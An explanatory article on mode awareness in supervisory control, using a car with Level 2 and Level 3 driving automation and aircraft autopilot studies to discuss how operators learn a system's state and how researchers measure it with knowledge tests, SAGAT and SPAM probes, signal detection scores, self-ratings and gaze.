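# Training people while they operate AI-enabled systems, and measuring whether they understand the system's state

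## What it means to understand a system's state

Many machines now do part of a task by themselves while a person does the rest. Pilots monitor an autopilot, and drivers a car that steers itself along a motorway. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this supervisory control. The supervisor handles the controls less than before but has to keep track of the machine as well as the task.

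The supervisor has to follow the system's state, which is what the system is doing now, including its active mode, its faults, its limits in present conditions and the tasks it leaves to the person. A mode is one of several settings that change how the system behaves and what it requires of its user. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control. A viewer starts a film with the remote in its video-recorder mode, the phone rings, and the viewer presses "mute". Nothing happens, because the mute button works only in television mode, and nothing on the remote shows which mode is active.

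A system's state includes its limits as well as its modes, and the limits of machine-learning systems can be hard to see. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that such systems can fail on data only slightly different from their training data, and says users need a clear view of where the system's competence ends.

### One car, three modes

Cars make a good continuing example, because one trip can give the driver three different jobs. The usual vocabulary comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Two of them matter most here. At Level 2 the automation steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch it and the road at all times. At Level 3 the automation does the watching as well,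 but it may issue a take-over request, a signal telling the driver to resume control within a limited time. The level describes the feature in use and not the car, so one car can move between levels during a drive. (The standard discourages the term "driving mode". Researchers use "mode" all the same.)

BMW has sold a car of this kind in Germany, the 7 Series. According to BMW's *Road to autonomous driving*, it was the first car approved to combine a Level 2 and a Level 3 system. A commuter who owns one might drive to the motorway herself, then switch on Level 2 at 120 km/h and take her hands off the wheel while still watching the traffic. When the traffic slows to a crawl, she activates Level 3 and starts answering messages. Then roadworks appear, the car issues a take-over request, and she has a few seconds to start driving again.

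| Mode | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | What the driver may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | The driver | The driver | Drive |
| Level 2, up to 130 km/h on motorways with divided carriageways | The car | The driver, at all times | Take both hands off the wheel, while staying ready to steer or brake at any moment |
| Level 3, up to 60 km/h in motorway traffic jams | The car | The car | Phone, read, write messages or watch video, while staying ready to resume driving within a few seconds of a take-over request |

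Speed, road type and weather are part of the operating domain, the conditions for which the makers designed the system. BMWBlog reports that the Level 3 feature does not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C.

The driver's duties in Level 2 and Level 3 are close to opposite, even though the two look much alike from the driver's seat, with the wheel turning by itself and the driver's hands and feet idle. PAVE (2026), a public education campaign, says that under the SAE levels a person using a Level 2 feature is driving even with both feet off the pedals, while a person using a Level 3 feature is not driving even in the driver's seat. The driver's conduct does not change these roles. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person still has the role of driver and is neglecting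 it. So if the commuter answers her messages in Level 2, the car is still in Level 2 and nobody is watching the road. BMW explains that this is why a camera checks the driver's attention in that mode.

A Level 3 car normally issues a take-over request when the conditions for the feature no longer hold or when the feature can no longer do the driving. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* adds that in rare cases, such as a mechanical failure of the vehicle, the driver may have to take over without any request. A driver could easily miss this exception and believe that the car will always give warning, which is usually but not always true.

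Three-mode cars are becoming less available in Germany and more available in China. In Germany, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop Level 3 from the 7 Series at its spring facelift, after Mercedes had paused its system; the technology was expensive and drivers could use it in few situations. China's industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, and a fleet of one of them had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reported that Volkswagen is testing Level 3 there and plans deliveries for 2027.

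Newer Level 3 systems are also faster. BYD now has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), and WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). In the BMW, speed is a clue to the mode because the car cannot be in Level 3 above 60 km/h. Once Level 3 works at ordinary motorway speeds, drivers lose that clue and depend on the display and their memory.

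### What a driver can know, and fail to know

Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what that mode requires of the user. *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, emphasizes that the driver should know at all times who is responsible for which part of the driving task. Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*, add that the driver should know the limits of the active system. Researchers have not settled on one wording, and Plum and Shi (2026), in *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving*, were still reviewing the variants in April 2026.

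Mode confusion is believing that the system is in a different mode from the one it is in. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* distinguishes it from mode error, which is carrying out an action that suits one mode while the system is in another. Mode confusion does not always lead to a harmful action. If the commuter thinks the car is in Level 2 when it is in Level 3, she watches the road unnecessarily and arrives slightly more tired. If she thinks it is in Level 3 when it is in Level 2, she reads when she should be watching the road.

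Three further terms cover the rest of what she might understand. A mental model is a person's lasting beliefs about how a system works, what it can do and where it fails. Situation awareness is perceiving what matters in the present situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. It covers the lorry ahead and the wet road as well as the automation, and the same review treats mode awareness as the part that concerns the system. Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the current conditions. SWOV notes that too much trust leads to hazardous use, while too little leads drivers to leave a useful feature switched off.

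A driver can have any of these without the others. Suppose the commuter has read the manual and knows the 60 km/h limit, but after a take-over she misreads the display's symbol for Level 2 and picks up her phone. Her mental model is sound, but her mode awareness has failed. Her neighbour, who never opened the manual, reads the same symbol correctly and knows he has to watch. His mental model is faulty, though, because he believes Level 2 will brake for any obstacle. A third driver may know both the mode and its limits and still overlook a motorcycle, a lapse in situation awareness that knowing more about the automation would not have prevented. Drivers can also trust the system more than their knowledge justifies. Someone may correctly say that Level 2 needs constant supervision, yet stop supervising it after fifty uneventful trips.

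These cases call for different remedies. More facts about Level 2 would help the neighbour and do very little for the commuter.

### From the cockpit to the car

The idea of mode awareness came from aviation. Psychologists had already described mode error in simple devices such as word processors, which change only when the user acts. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this description no longer fitted the airliner cockpit. The flight management system, which can fly an aircraft from take-off to landing along a programmed path, changed modes without a direct command, for instance when the aircraft reached a target altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe condition. The same action could also have different effects at different moments. In their account of the 1990 crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft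 happened to be within 200 feet of the earlier target, which put it into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact.

A person using such a system can make a mistake by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods therefore defined mode awareness as the ability "to track and to anticipate the behavior of automated systems", which requires more than knowing the current setting.

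Sarter and Woods tested what twenty airline pilots knew about their cockpit automation by asking them to fly a mission in a part-task simulator. The scenario included events that would reveal this knowledge, and the researchers also questioned the pilots in quiet phases and afterwards. During an aborted take-off, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle had control of thrust, so they did not disconnect it. In the debriefing, 15% of these pilots could correctly describe which modes had been active. Sarter and Woods called such knowledge inert because the pilots had it but could not apply it when they needed it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them explained that he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

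A study of twenty pilots in one scenario cannot establish how common these failures are, and the aircraft are now more than thirty years old. It does show that knowledge, awareness and correct action do not always occur together in trained professionals, as in the commuter example. Some pilots had the knowledge without the awareness, and one took the right action without either.

Andre and Degani applied the idea to cars, starting from an incident that happened to Degani. On a rainy night he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and the car had no indicator to remind him. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot and the car slowed. Just below 40, the cruise control became active again, the car jolted forward, and he lost control as it entered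 an intersection, which was luckily empty.

They then modelled the cruise control as a set of states with rules for moving between them. To predict what it will do next, a driver needs to have an accurate model of those states and rules, see the events that trigger a change, and know the current state. The car did not show the current state, because the switches sat in the same position whether the cruise control was on with no speed set, or engaged but overridden by the driver's foot on the accelerator. When the driver lifted his foot, the car would keep slowing down in the first state and resume 40 in the second. Even with a perfect mental model, he could not have told the two apart without remembering what he had done ten miles earlier.

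The problem has since spread to driving automation with several levels. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviews the literature on displays that show the mode. Of the 103 papers it included, 45 came from aviation and 42 from automated driving.

### Training people and informing them

The cruise control case shows that training has limits, and the pilot study shows that displays do too. Sarter and Woods traced poor mode awareness to two causes, faulty mental models and opaque displays, and proposed a remedy for each. In one cockpit, the pilot entered vertical speed and flight path angle in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost identical. The sensible fix is a better window. But however clear the window is, a pilot who does not know that a mode can change by itself will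 not think to look at it.

The commuter might get help in three ways. Training before first use can be a manual, a video, or half an hour with the dealer or in a simulator. Training during use teaches people while they do the real task with the real system, through prompts, feedback, explanations or short lessons. For example, if she looks down for too long in Level 2, the car might afterwards explain that nobody else was watching the road in this mode. The third is a display that only reports state, which shows her the active mode and leaves her to work out what it requires of her.

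In practice the last two overlap. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found displays ranging from a plain on/off sign to statements of the driver's duties, such as an instruction to keep hands on the wheel. Some displays also show upcoming changes. *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* compared several designs in an online simulation and found that combining this information with information about the automation's reliability best supported understanding. In *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues built a display for the commuter's situation, where one car has several modes on one trip, and noted how little research existed on that situation.

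A display of this kind may make a driver perform well while it is in view. Her performance shows whether she has learned anything only when the prompt is absent or when she meets a situation it never covered. Conversely, a driver may remember a lesson perfectly but, like the pilots, fail to use it when it applies.

Anyone who deploys such a system therefore faces three questions. Can users learn to understand its state while they operate it and are responsible for the outcome? Which measurements show that they understand it, given that users can answer correctly without being able to apply what they know, or act correctly without understanding the state? And how should the criterion, the score or behaviour that counts as sufficient understanding, differ between an airline pilot with yearly checks and a commuter who has just picked up a car, or between a traffic jam and a motorway at 120 km/h?

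## Theory: what people can and cannot learn by using a system

People learn most machines by using them. In a simple account of this learning, users predict what the system will do, see what it does, and correct their mental model when the two differ. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) describes drivers this way. It treats a mental model as something that makes predictions, such as that the car will speed up when the driver steps on the accelerator. After many trips with driving automation, the driver also has a model of the automation. She compares its predictions with what she learns from the display and the car's movements, and the result changes both her trust and her model.

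Suppose the commuter is in her first week with Level 2. She expects the car to slow down behind a lorry, and it does, so she has nothing to correct. She also expects it to keep its lane where old and new road markings cross, but it drifts to the left. This teaches her that crossed markings can make the car drift, but only because she had expected otherwise, was watching, and guessed the right cause. If she had blamed the wind, she would have drawn the wrong conclusion about why the car drifts.

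Some beliefs get far more of this correction than others. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction*, a 2024 paper on predictive models of users, notes that driving involves predictions over milliseconds (how the vehicle will move), seconds (what other road users will do) and minutes (how a route will turn out). The commuter tests her beliefs about steering and braking all the time, but she may go years without testing her belief that the car always gives warning before it stops driving.

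People can learn from even one experience when the difference is plain. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' mental models became more accurate after a single failure, although their trust did not change. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on in-vehicle automation, also found that wrong mental models became more accurate with experience, but concluded that trial and error without other information was not enough for stable trust.

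Drivers also tend to correct over-trust late, because they usually recognise it only in hindsight. Liu and Hiraoka define over-trust as trusting the system in a situation it cannot handle. A driver who knew at the time that the system could not handle the situation would probably not trust it. If the limit is dangerous, she may first learn of it from an accident.

### Limits that rarely appear

Let *p* be the fraction of trips on which a particular limit appears. If trips are independent, the chance of never meeting that limit in *n* trips is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a limit that appears on one trip in 500, this chance is 0.998^100, or about 82%, after 100 trips and 37% after 500. It falls to 5% only after about 1,500 trips, which would take the commuter about three years at ten trips a week.

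A clean record is therefore weak evidence. Even if the limit had a 3% chance of appearing on each trip, about one driver in twenty would complete 100 trips without encountering it.

Real systems have many limits. If the car has ten independent ones, each showing on one trip in 500, the commuter has an 86% chance of meeting at least one in her first 100 trips, but on average she will meet only about two of the ten. She may reasonably conclude that she now knows the system's weaknesses. Trips are also not independent. A limit that depends on snow has a *p* of zero all summer, so a driver who buys the car in April can have six months of good experience without learning how the system performs in snow. The AAA Foundation, in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models...*, concluded that drivers often understand a system's limits less well than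 the rest of it, which these gaps in experience may partly explain.

Research on risky choices suggests that people can underweight a rare event even after experiencing it. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions: Beyond Sample Error* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a gap between two ways of learning about a risk. People who read a description of the odds give rare events too much weight, while people who learn from experience behave as if they give them too little. Some researchers attribute this gap to small samples, which often contain no rare event, but the paper's subtitle suggests that this is not the full explanation. If so, a driver who has met one of the system's limits once may still act as though it were rarer than it is.

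The obvious remedy is to tell people about rare events. *Super-underweighting of rare events* (2016) gives the example of a tourist in a region where the daily risk of catching a disease is 1 in 200. He may well leave without falling ill, so he could learn the risk only from other people's health records. The paper cites earlier work in which descriptions led people to give rare events more weight in their choices, especially when they had little experience. That favours telling the commuter about the system's limits early, before she has made a hundred uneventful trips. However, as the paper's title indicates, people given repeated summaries can give rare events even less weight, perhaps because most summaries report that nothing happened.

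People can also forget what they once knew about a system as they use it. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, analysed 44 rules for when four autopilot modes on a Boeing 737 switch on and off. He proposed that pilots forget conditions that are almost always true, which he called frequential simplification. For example, pressing the altitude-hold button makes the aircraft hold its altitude, provided that it is not following the radio beam down to the runway. Pilots rarely want to level off while following the beam, so they forget this condition. When they do need to level off there, they press the button repeatedly and nothing happens.

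The same idea fits the aborted take-offs in Sarter and Woods's simulator. Javaux explains that above 64 knots, pulling back the thrust levers disconnects the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the throttle stays connected and pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot switches it off first. Pilots usually practised aborting above 64 knots. Javaux called his results preliminary because he relied on interviews with instructors to estimate how often conditions held, and because he was mostly explaining difficulties that researchers already knew about. But instructors confirmed several difficulties that he had predicted from the rules.

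### Differences that the user never sees

Users learn nothing from a limit they do not notice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines on the way to San Francisco. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course with larger and larger corrections. When it could correct no further, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive from which the crew only just recovered. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously and should also monitor whatever they control for unusual movements.

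Successful recoveries are even harder to learn from. If low sun blinds the commuter's lane camera for a second and the car holds its course until the markings reappear, she counts another success, although the car came close to a limit that could matter on the next bend. If a limit shows on one trip in 500 but she notices it only a quarter of the time, she can learn from only one trip in 2,000. Her chance of going 100 trips without a lesson rises from 82% to 95%.

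A software update creates a different problem because it can make a correct mental model wrong overnight. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) includes this among the things every driver should know. It adds that even the engineers don't know some of the limits, since the systems rely on trained networks and the only way to find out what the car will do in a given situation is to try it. After an update, the driver has no experience of any behaviour that changed (*n* = 0), but she keeps her old confidence and habits. Borrowing a neighbour's car has much the same effect, except that the driver knows she is in a different car.

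### Bainbridge's argument and the replies to it

Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the automation and take over when it failed. She argued that this takes away the practice operators need to do those two tasks.

She argues first that manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. He takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. He also needs knowledge that develops only through use and feedback, and that people retrieve efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice is not enough, because students have no framework for making sense of it. The operator also lacks a feel for the present state of the plant. Manual operators would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before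 their shift to get one, but an operator facing a sudden failure has to act on very little information.

The operator cannot make up for this by watching closely, either. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most operator training.

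*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies she described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. This is to be expected if reliability itself deprives people of practice. Strauch added that automation can hide weaknesses that were there from the start. He described an airline captain who had failed two qualifying flight tests before passing on the second attempt, and who usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. In 1994, in cloud and snow, he failed to watch the airspeed, which the autopilot did not control, and the aircraft crashed.

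How far this applies depends on how much time people have. *AI and the ironies of automation*, which applies Bainbridge's points to AI agents, advises readers to ask how strict the time limits are in their own setting. Someone checking a software agent's work at a desk can often stop and look things up, while the commuter has a few seconds. Bainbridge would probably have agreed, since she ended by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. She also reported a study in which pilots handling aircraft emergencies planned further ahead with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think.

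Casner and Hutchins reply more hopefully that people can learn to work with automation if somebody teaches them. By their account, the airline crash rate stayed level as advanced autopilots spread through the fleet between 1983 and 1996. It fell only in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines began teaching pilots how automation works and how it affects attention. They say that cockpits, regulations and the pool of pilots changed little in those years. The timing suggests that training helped, but an industry-wide correlation cannot show that it caused the fall.

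Bainbridge's argument applies to some driving skills more than others. The commuter still drives herself to the motorway every morning, so she keeps practising steering and braking, but that drive gives her no practice at recognising when Level 2 is about to reach a limit.

### The case for and against training during use

If useful knowledge develops only through use and feedback, it makes sense to teach it during the real task. A driver who is taught about faded lane markings just after the car has drifted learns the lesson while seeing the road and display that should later bring it to mind. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied could describe the modes but did not use what they knew, and they seem to have lacked this link between their knowledge and the situations where they needed it.

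Immediate feedback could also reveal differences that the driver would otherwise miss. After low sun blinds the car for a second, it could notify the commuter that it had lost the markings. This would raise the share of limits she notices, though not how often they appear. In the earlier example, it would bring her chance of going without a lesson back down from 95% to 82%. She would still depend on someone telling her about limits she never meets.

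The alternatives have weaknesses too. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) argues that people are unlikely to spend enough time and effort studying examples of an autopilot's behaviour before they use it. Manuals are a poor substitute for training, and they keep getting longer. Casner and Hutchins count 342 pages for a Boeing 727 in 1970 and about 2,700 for an Airbus A320 today. They observe that pilots do most of their learning after initial training, in the aircraft, beside a more experienced colleague. They suggest that a car could play a similar role by pointing out a cyclist who is hard to see or a junction where the driver would do better to switch the automation off. They also warn that drivers dislike being told how to drive.

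There are serious objections to training people while they operate a system. Drivers often most need a lesson when they have the least attention to spare, and reading a message takes their eyes off the road. Help can also add to the work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Following advice also gives people little practice in thinking for themselves. Bainbridge wondered, too, whether a display that is too easy to take in might teach the operator less about the process.

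The most serious objection to learning by use is that it can be dangerous. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* also warns of this when the autopilot is new to the user. Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, propose that operators of military drone swarms practise in simulation first. Operators would learn what the system can do in simple and complex conditions, then see how this changes as conditions change, and finally plan and run whole missions, with feedback on their choices. The researchers argue that time pressure and workload make it harder to form sound predictions, and all learning from use depends on such predictions. The paper reports no results.

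A simulator can also produce rare failures on demand. Nobody can safely do that on the road, and Bainbridge thought that deliberately raising the failure rate would destroy the operator's trust.

The two sides expect different results from experiments:

| What the experimenter tests | If the case for training during use is right | If the case against it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Performance after the prompts stop | Drivers still predict mode changes and limits better than drivers who only read a manual | The advantage disappears with the prompts |
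| Performance in heavy traffic or during a take-over | Prompts help most here, because the lesson fits the moment | Prompts slow the response or draw the driver's eyes from the road |
| The first few trips | Prompts prevent most dangerous mistakes | Drivers make more dangerous mistakes than those who practised in a simulator first |
| A new situation with the same underlying limit | Drivers recognise the limit | Drivers know only the cases that the prompts covered |

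Both sides should expect drivers to do badly on limits they have neither met nor heard about, and on behaviour that an update has changed without notice. Experiments can easily miss this. If the automation fails three times in an hour's simulator session, participants meet its limits far more often than an owner would, and may learn them far better. At the other extreme, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh's *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* asked people questions during a task to make them think about the information, but used an AI adviser that was always right, so participants could not learn when it might be wrong.

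## How understanding of system state is measured

Researchers can't directly observe what drivers understand, so they infer it from what drivers say, where they look and how they operate the car, all of which also depend on other things. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, write that they know of no standardised way to measure mode awareness in driving. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* found 23 studies that had tried to measure it, using methods that included pausing a simulator and handing out a survey afterwards.

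Some measures assess lasting knowledge, and others assess awareness at a particular moment. Plum and Shi call these Type 1 and Type 2 awareness, and *From Concept to Action* (2024) sets out a study that would compare a similar pair in drivers. A questionnaire completed at home can measure only lasting knowledge. To find out whether a driver knows that her car is in Level 2 at a given moment, researchers have to question or observe her at that moment.

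| Measure | Can researchers use it during real operation? | What it disturbs | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Only before or after a trip | Nothing during the drive, but a test beforehand can teach the answers | Lasting knowledge |
| Questions with the task frozen | No, it needs a simulator | The flow of the task, and possibly how often the driver checks the mode afterwards | Momentary awareness |
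| Questions with the task running | Yes, when the driver can spare the attention | Attention to the road | Momentary awareness |
| Self-ratings | Usually after the trip | Very little | The driver's opinion of her own awareness, or her trust |
| Gaze | Yes, with a suitable camera | Very little, unless she has to wear the equipment | Momentary attention |
| Secondary tasks and mode errors | Yes, by observation | Very little, unless researchers add the task themselves | Momentary behaviour, which may reflect awareness |
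| Response to a take-over request or a failure | Yes for requests, but staged failures belong in a simulator | A staged failure can change how the driver behaves from then on | Momentary readiness to act |

### Knowledge tests

A knowledge test, given when a person isn't using the system, measures what she believes about it. One item for the commuter might be the true-or-false statement "In Level 2, the car always warns me before it stops steering." Another might have her identify the mode that a symbol on the display stands for.

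The simplest score is the percentage correct, but guessing inflates it. On a true-or-false test of 20 items, a driver who knows 8 answers and guesses the other 12 will average 14 correct, or 70%. Open questions avoid this problem, but somebody has to mark the answers. Scoring topics separately also helps. A driver who scores 95% may have missed only one question, but if it was the one about who watches the road in Level 2, she is not ready to use the system.

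Researchers can measure what people learn from a drive by giving them the test before and after it. Kurpiers and colleagues warn that merely recalling information increases a person's knowledge of it, so some of the improvement may come from the first test. A study of training during use therefore needs a comparison group that takes the same tests and drives the same route without the training.

Researchers must also decide how much to teach participants before the first test. Kurpiers and colleagues recommend teaching everyone when the aim is to compare ways of supporting mode awareness, because participants then start with similar knowledge. They advise against extensive teaching when the aim is to get a system approved. An untaught car buyer may understand the system much less well than a participant who has just been taught about it.

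### Questions during the task

The best-known way to test momentary awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed for military pilots. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues describe the procedure in *Situation Awareness Measurement*. Researchers first interview experts and analyse the task to establish what the operator needs to know. They then run the task in a simulator, freeze it at random moments and blank the displays. The operator answers questions about the situation at the moment of the freeze, and a computer records the answers, which researchers can check against the true state of the simulation.

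The questions cover perception, understanding and anticipation. For the commuter they could be:

- Which mode is active?
- Who has to watch the road at this moment?
- What will the car do if the lane markings end in 200 metres?

Each answer is right or wrong, so the score is the percentage correct for each question or level. Researchers usually mix in questions about speed and traffic, partly to keep the driver from guessing that the study is about modes.

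Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI*, propose using SAGAT to test explanations of AI systems too. They would ask users what the system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in a similar case. Someone supervising a planning program might have to name the plan it is following, the constraint that ruled out a shorter plan, and the change that would make it choose a different one.

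Researchers disagree about how much the pauses matter. Endsley, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, reported two studies in which SAGAT was not intrusive. But Salmon and colleagues list intrusion on the main task among its drawbacks, and the systematic review notes that pausing makes the experience less immersive. The pauses may also inflate scores for mode awareness. Once the commuter has had to say which mode she is in, she may check the display more often in case the question comes up again, and this improvement might not last when she drives her own car. SAGAT also depends on memory, because the screens are blank during the questions. A driver who can find the mode on the display in half a second, but does not keep it in mind, will get the answer wrong.

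In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators answer questions while the task continues and their displays stay on. Its developers designed it for air traffic controllers, who receive the questions by telephone. Salmon and colleagues give the example of asking which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to pick up the phone measures workload, and the time she takes to give a correct answer measures awareness.

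In a car, a voice could ask the commuter whether she is ready for a question, and then ask who has to watch the road. Suppose that on an open motorway she accepts after two seconds and answers correctly after one, but near roadworks she accepts after six seconds and answers after three. The longer wait before accepting suggests that she is busier, and the slower answer suggests that she did not have the mode in mind and had to check it. Response times are harder to interpret when a question has only two possible answers, because a driver who guesses will be right half the time and may answer very quickly.

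SPAM can work on a real road, but it still interrupts the driver. Salmon and colleagues question whether it is less intrusive than a freeze, and point out that a question can direct attention to the thing it asks about. In a moving car, a question may also draw the driver's eyes from traffic to the display.

Alternatively, the driver can describe her thoughts as she drives. According to Kurpiers and colleagues, this doesn't rely on memory and can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to ask about. But the commentaries are hard to compare, and talking may change what people think about and how they drive.

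### Scoring the answers

Suppose a researcher stops the commuter's simulated drive ten times in Level 3 and ten times in Level 2, and each time asks who is responsible for watching the road.

| Actual mode | She answers "the car" | She answers "I am" |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 (10 probes) | 9, correct | 1, a harmless error |
| Level 2 (10 probes) | 4, dangerous errors | 6, correct |

She is right on 15 of 20 probes, an accuracy of 75%. But in Level 2, where she has to watch the road herself, she is wrong on 4 of 10, a dangerous error rate of 40%.

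Accuracy also depends on how the researcher divides the probes between the modes. The same driver would be expected to score 87% if nine-tenths of the probes came in Level 3, but 63% if nine-tenths came in Level 2. The dangerous error rate doesn't depend on this split because it uses only the Level 2 probes. But that rate alone cannot show whether she has trouble telling the modes apart or tends to answer "the car" whenever she is unsure.

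Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing judgements between two possibilities, separates these explanations. It assumes that at each probe the driver has some impression that the car is in charge. This impression varies in strength from moment to moment but is stronger on average in Level 3. She answers "the car" whenever its strength exceeds a threshold.

*H* is the proportion of Level 3 probes that she answers with "the car" (0.9), and *F* is the same proportion for Level 2 probes (0.4). The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.4) is −0.25.

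Sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.5

Bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½(1.28 − 0.25) ≈ −0.5

Sensitivity is the distance between her average impressions in the two modes. A value of zero would mean she answered "the car" equally often in both, and her 1.5 means she can tell them apart fairly well but far from perfectly. Bias is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between those averages. Here it is negative, which means a fairly weak impression is enough for her to answer "the car", so she leans towards trusting it when she is unsure.

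Suppose a second driver answers "the car" on 6 of the Level 3 probes and 1 of the Level 2 probes. His accuracy is also 75% and his sensitivity is also about 1.5, but his bias is about +0.5 and his dangerous error rate is only 10%. He spends some of his time in Level 3 watching the road when he does not need to.

The two statistics point to different remedies. If the commuter moved her threshold to the midpoint, her dangerous error rate would fall from 40% to about 22%, even if she got no better at telling the modes apart. A simple rule such as "if in doubt, watch the road" might achieve this. To get errors in both modes down to 10%, she would need a sensitivity of about 2.6, which probably requires a clearer display or better knowledge of what it means. Because an error in Level 2 can kill someone and an error in Level 3 only wastes effort, the safest drivers should have a positive bias.

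She can have a negative bias without trusting the car too much. If she spends most of her commute in Level 3, "the car" is a sensible guess when she is unsure. Ten probes per mode is also a very small sample. Four errors out of ten are compatible with a true error rate from about 17% to 69%, and the real uncertainty may be greater, because a driver who misreads one symbol can give the same wrong answer at several probes in a row. A perfect score cannot be used directly because *z*(1) is infinite, so analysts commonly add half a response to each count and one to each number of probes, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11.

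### Self-ratings

Self-ratings are quick and cheap. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), also originally for pilots, asks people after the task to rate ten aspects of it from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern the attention the person could supply, such as spare mental capacity. The remaining three concern understanding, such as familiarity with the situation. The usual formula is:

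SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Scores range from −14 to 46. If the commuter has been reading messages in Level 2 because she thought the car was in Level 3, and nothing went wrong, she might rate each demand item 2, each supply item 5 and each understanding item 6. Her score would be 18 − (6 − 20) = 32, which is high even though she was wrong about the mode throughout. Kurpiers and colleagues advise against using self-ratings as an indicator of mode awareness because people cannot report a misconception they do not know they have. Salmon and colleagues add that people may forget the periods when their awareness was low, and that how well the task went can affect their ratings.

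Confidence ratings are more useful when paired with questions that have a correct answer. The Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA), a military method, gives people true-or-false statements during the task and asks them to rate their confidence in each answer from very low to very high. The commuter might see "The car is watching the road" and answer "true, very high confidence". If she felt very sure about ten statements but got only six right, she is overconfident and unlikely to check the display when she most needs to. QUASA interrupts the task, as other probes do, so researchers on a public road may have to wait until the car has stopped to collect confidence ratings.

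Trust scales measure a person's general attitude to the system. The widely used scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury asks people to rate twelve statements, such as "I am wary of the system", from 1 to 7. One trust score cannot show whether trust is calibrated, so researchers need to measure trust in at least two conditions and compare it with the system's reliability in each. If the commuter's rating is 6 on a dry afternoon and still 6 in heavy rain, which the lane camera handles badly, her trust is not changing with the system's reliability.

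### Gaze

Researchers often use eye movements to judge whether a driver knows her role, because a driver who has to watch the road should be looking at it. The simplest measure is the attention ratio, the share of time she spends looking at a particular area. If she looks at the road for eight minutes of a ten-minute Level 2 drive, the ratio is 80%. Researchers can also measure how soon she looks at the mode display after the mode changes.

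Researchers need to report the longest glances as well as the ratio, because an average can hide a dangerous pattern. The other 120 seconds could be 120 one-second glances or ten twelve-second glances, and a car at 120 km/h travels 400 metres in twelve seconds.

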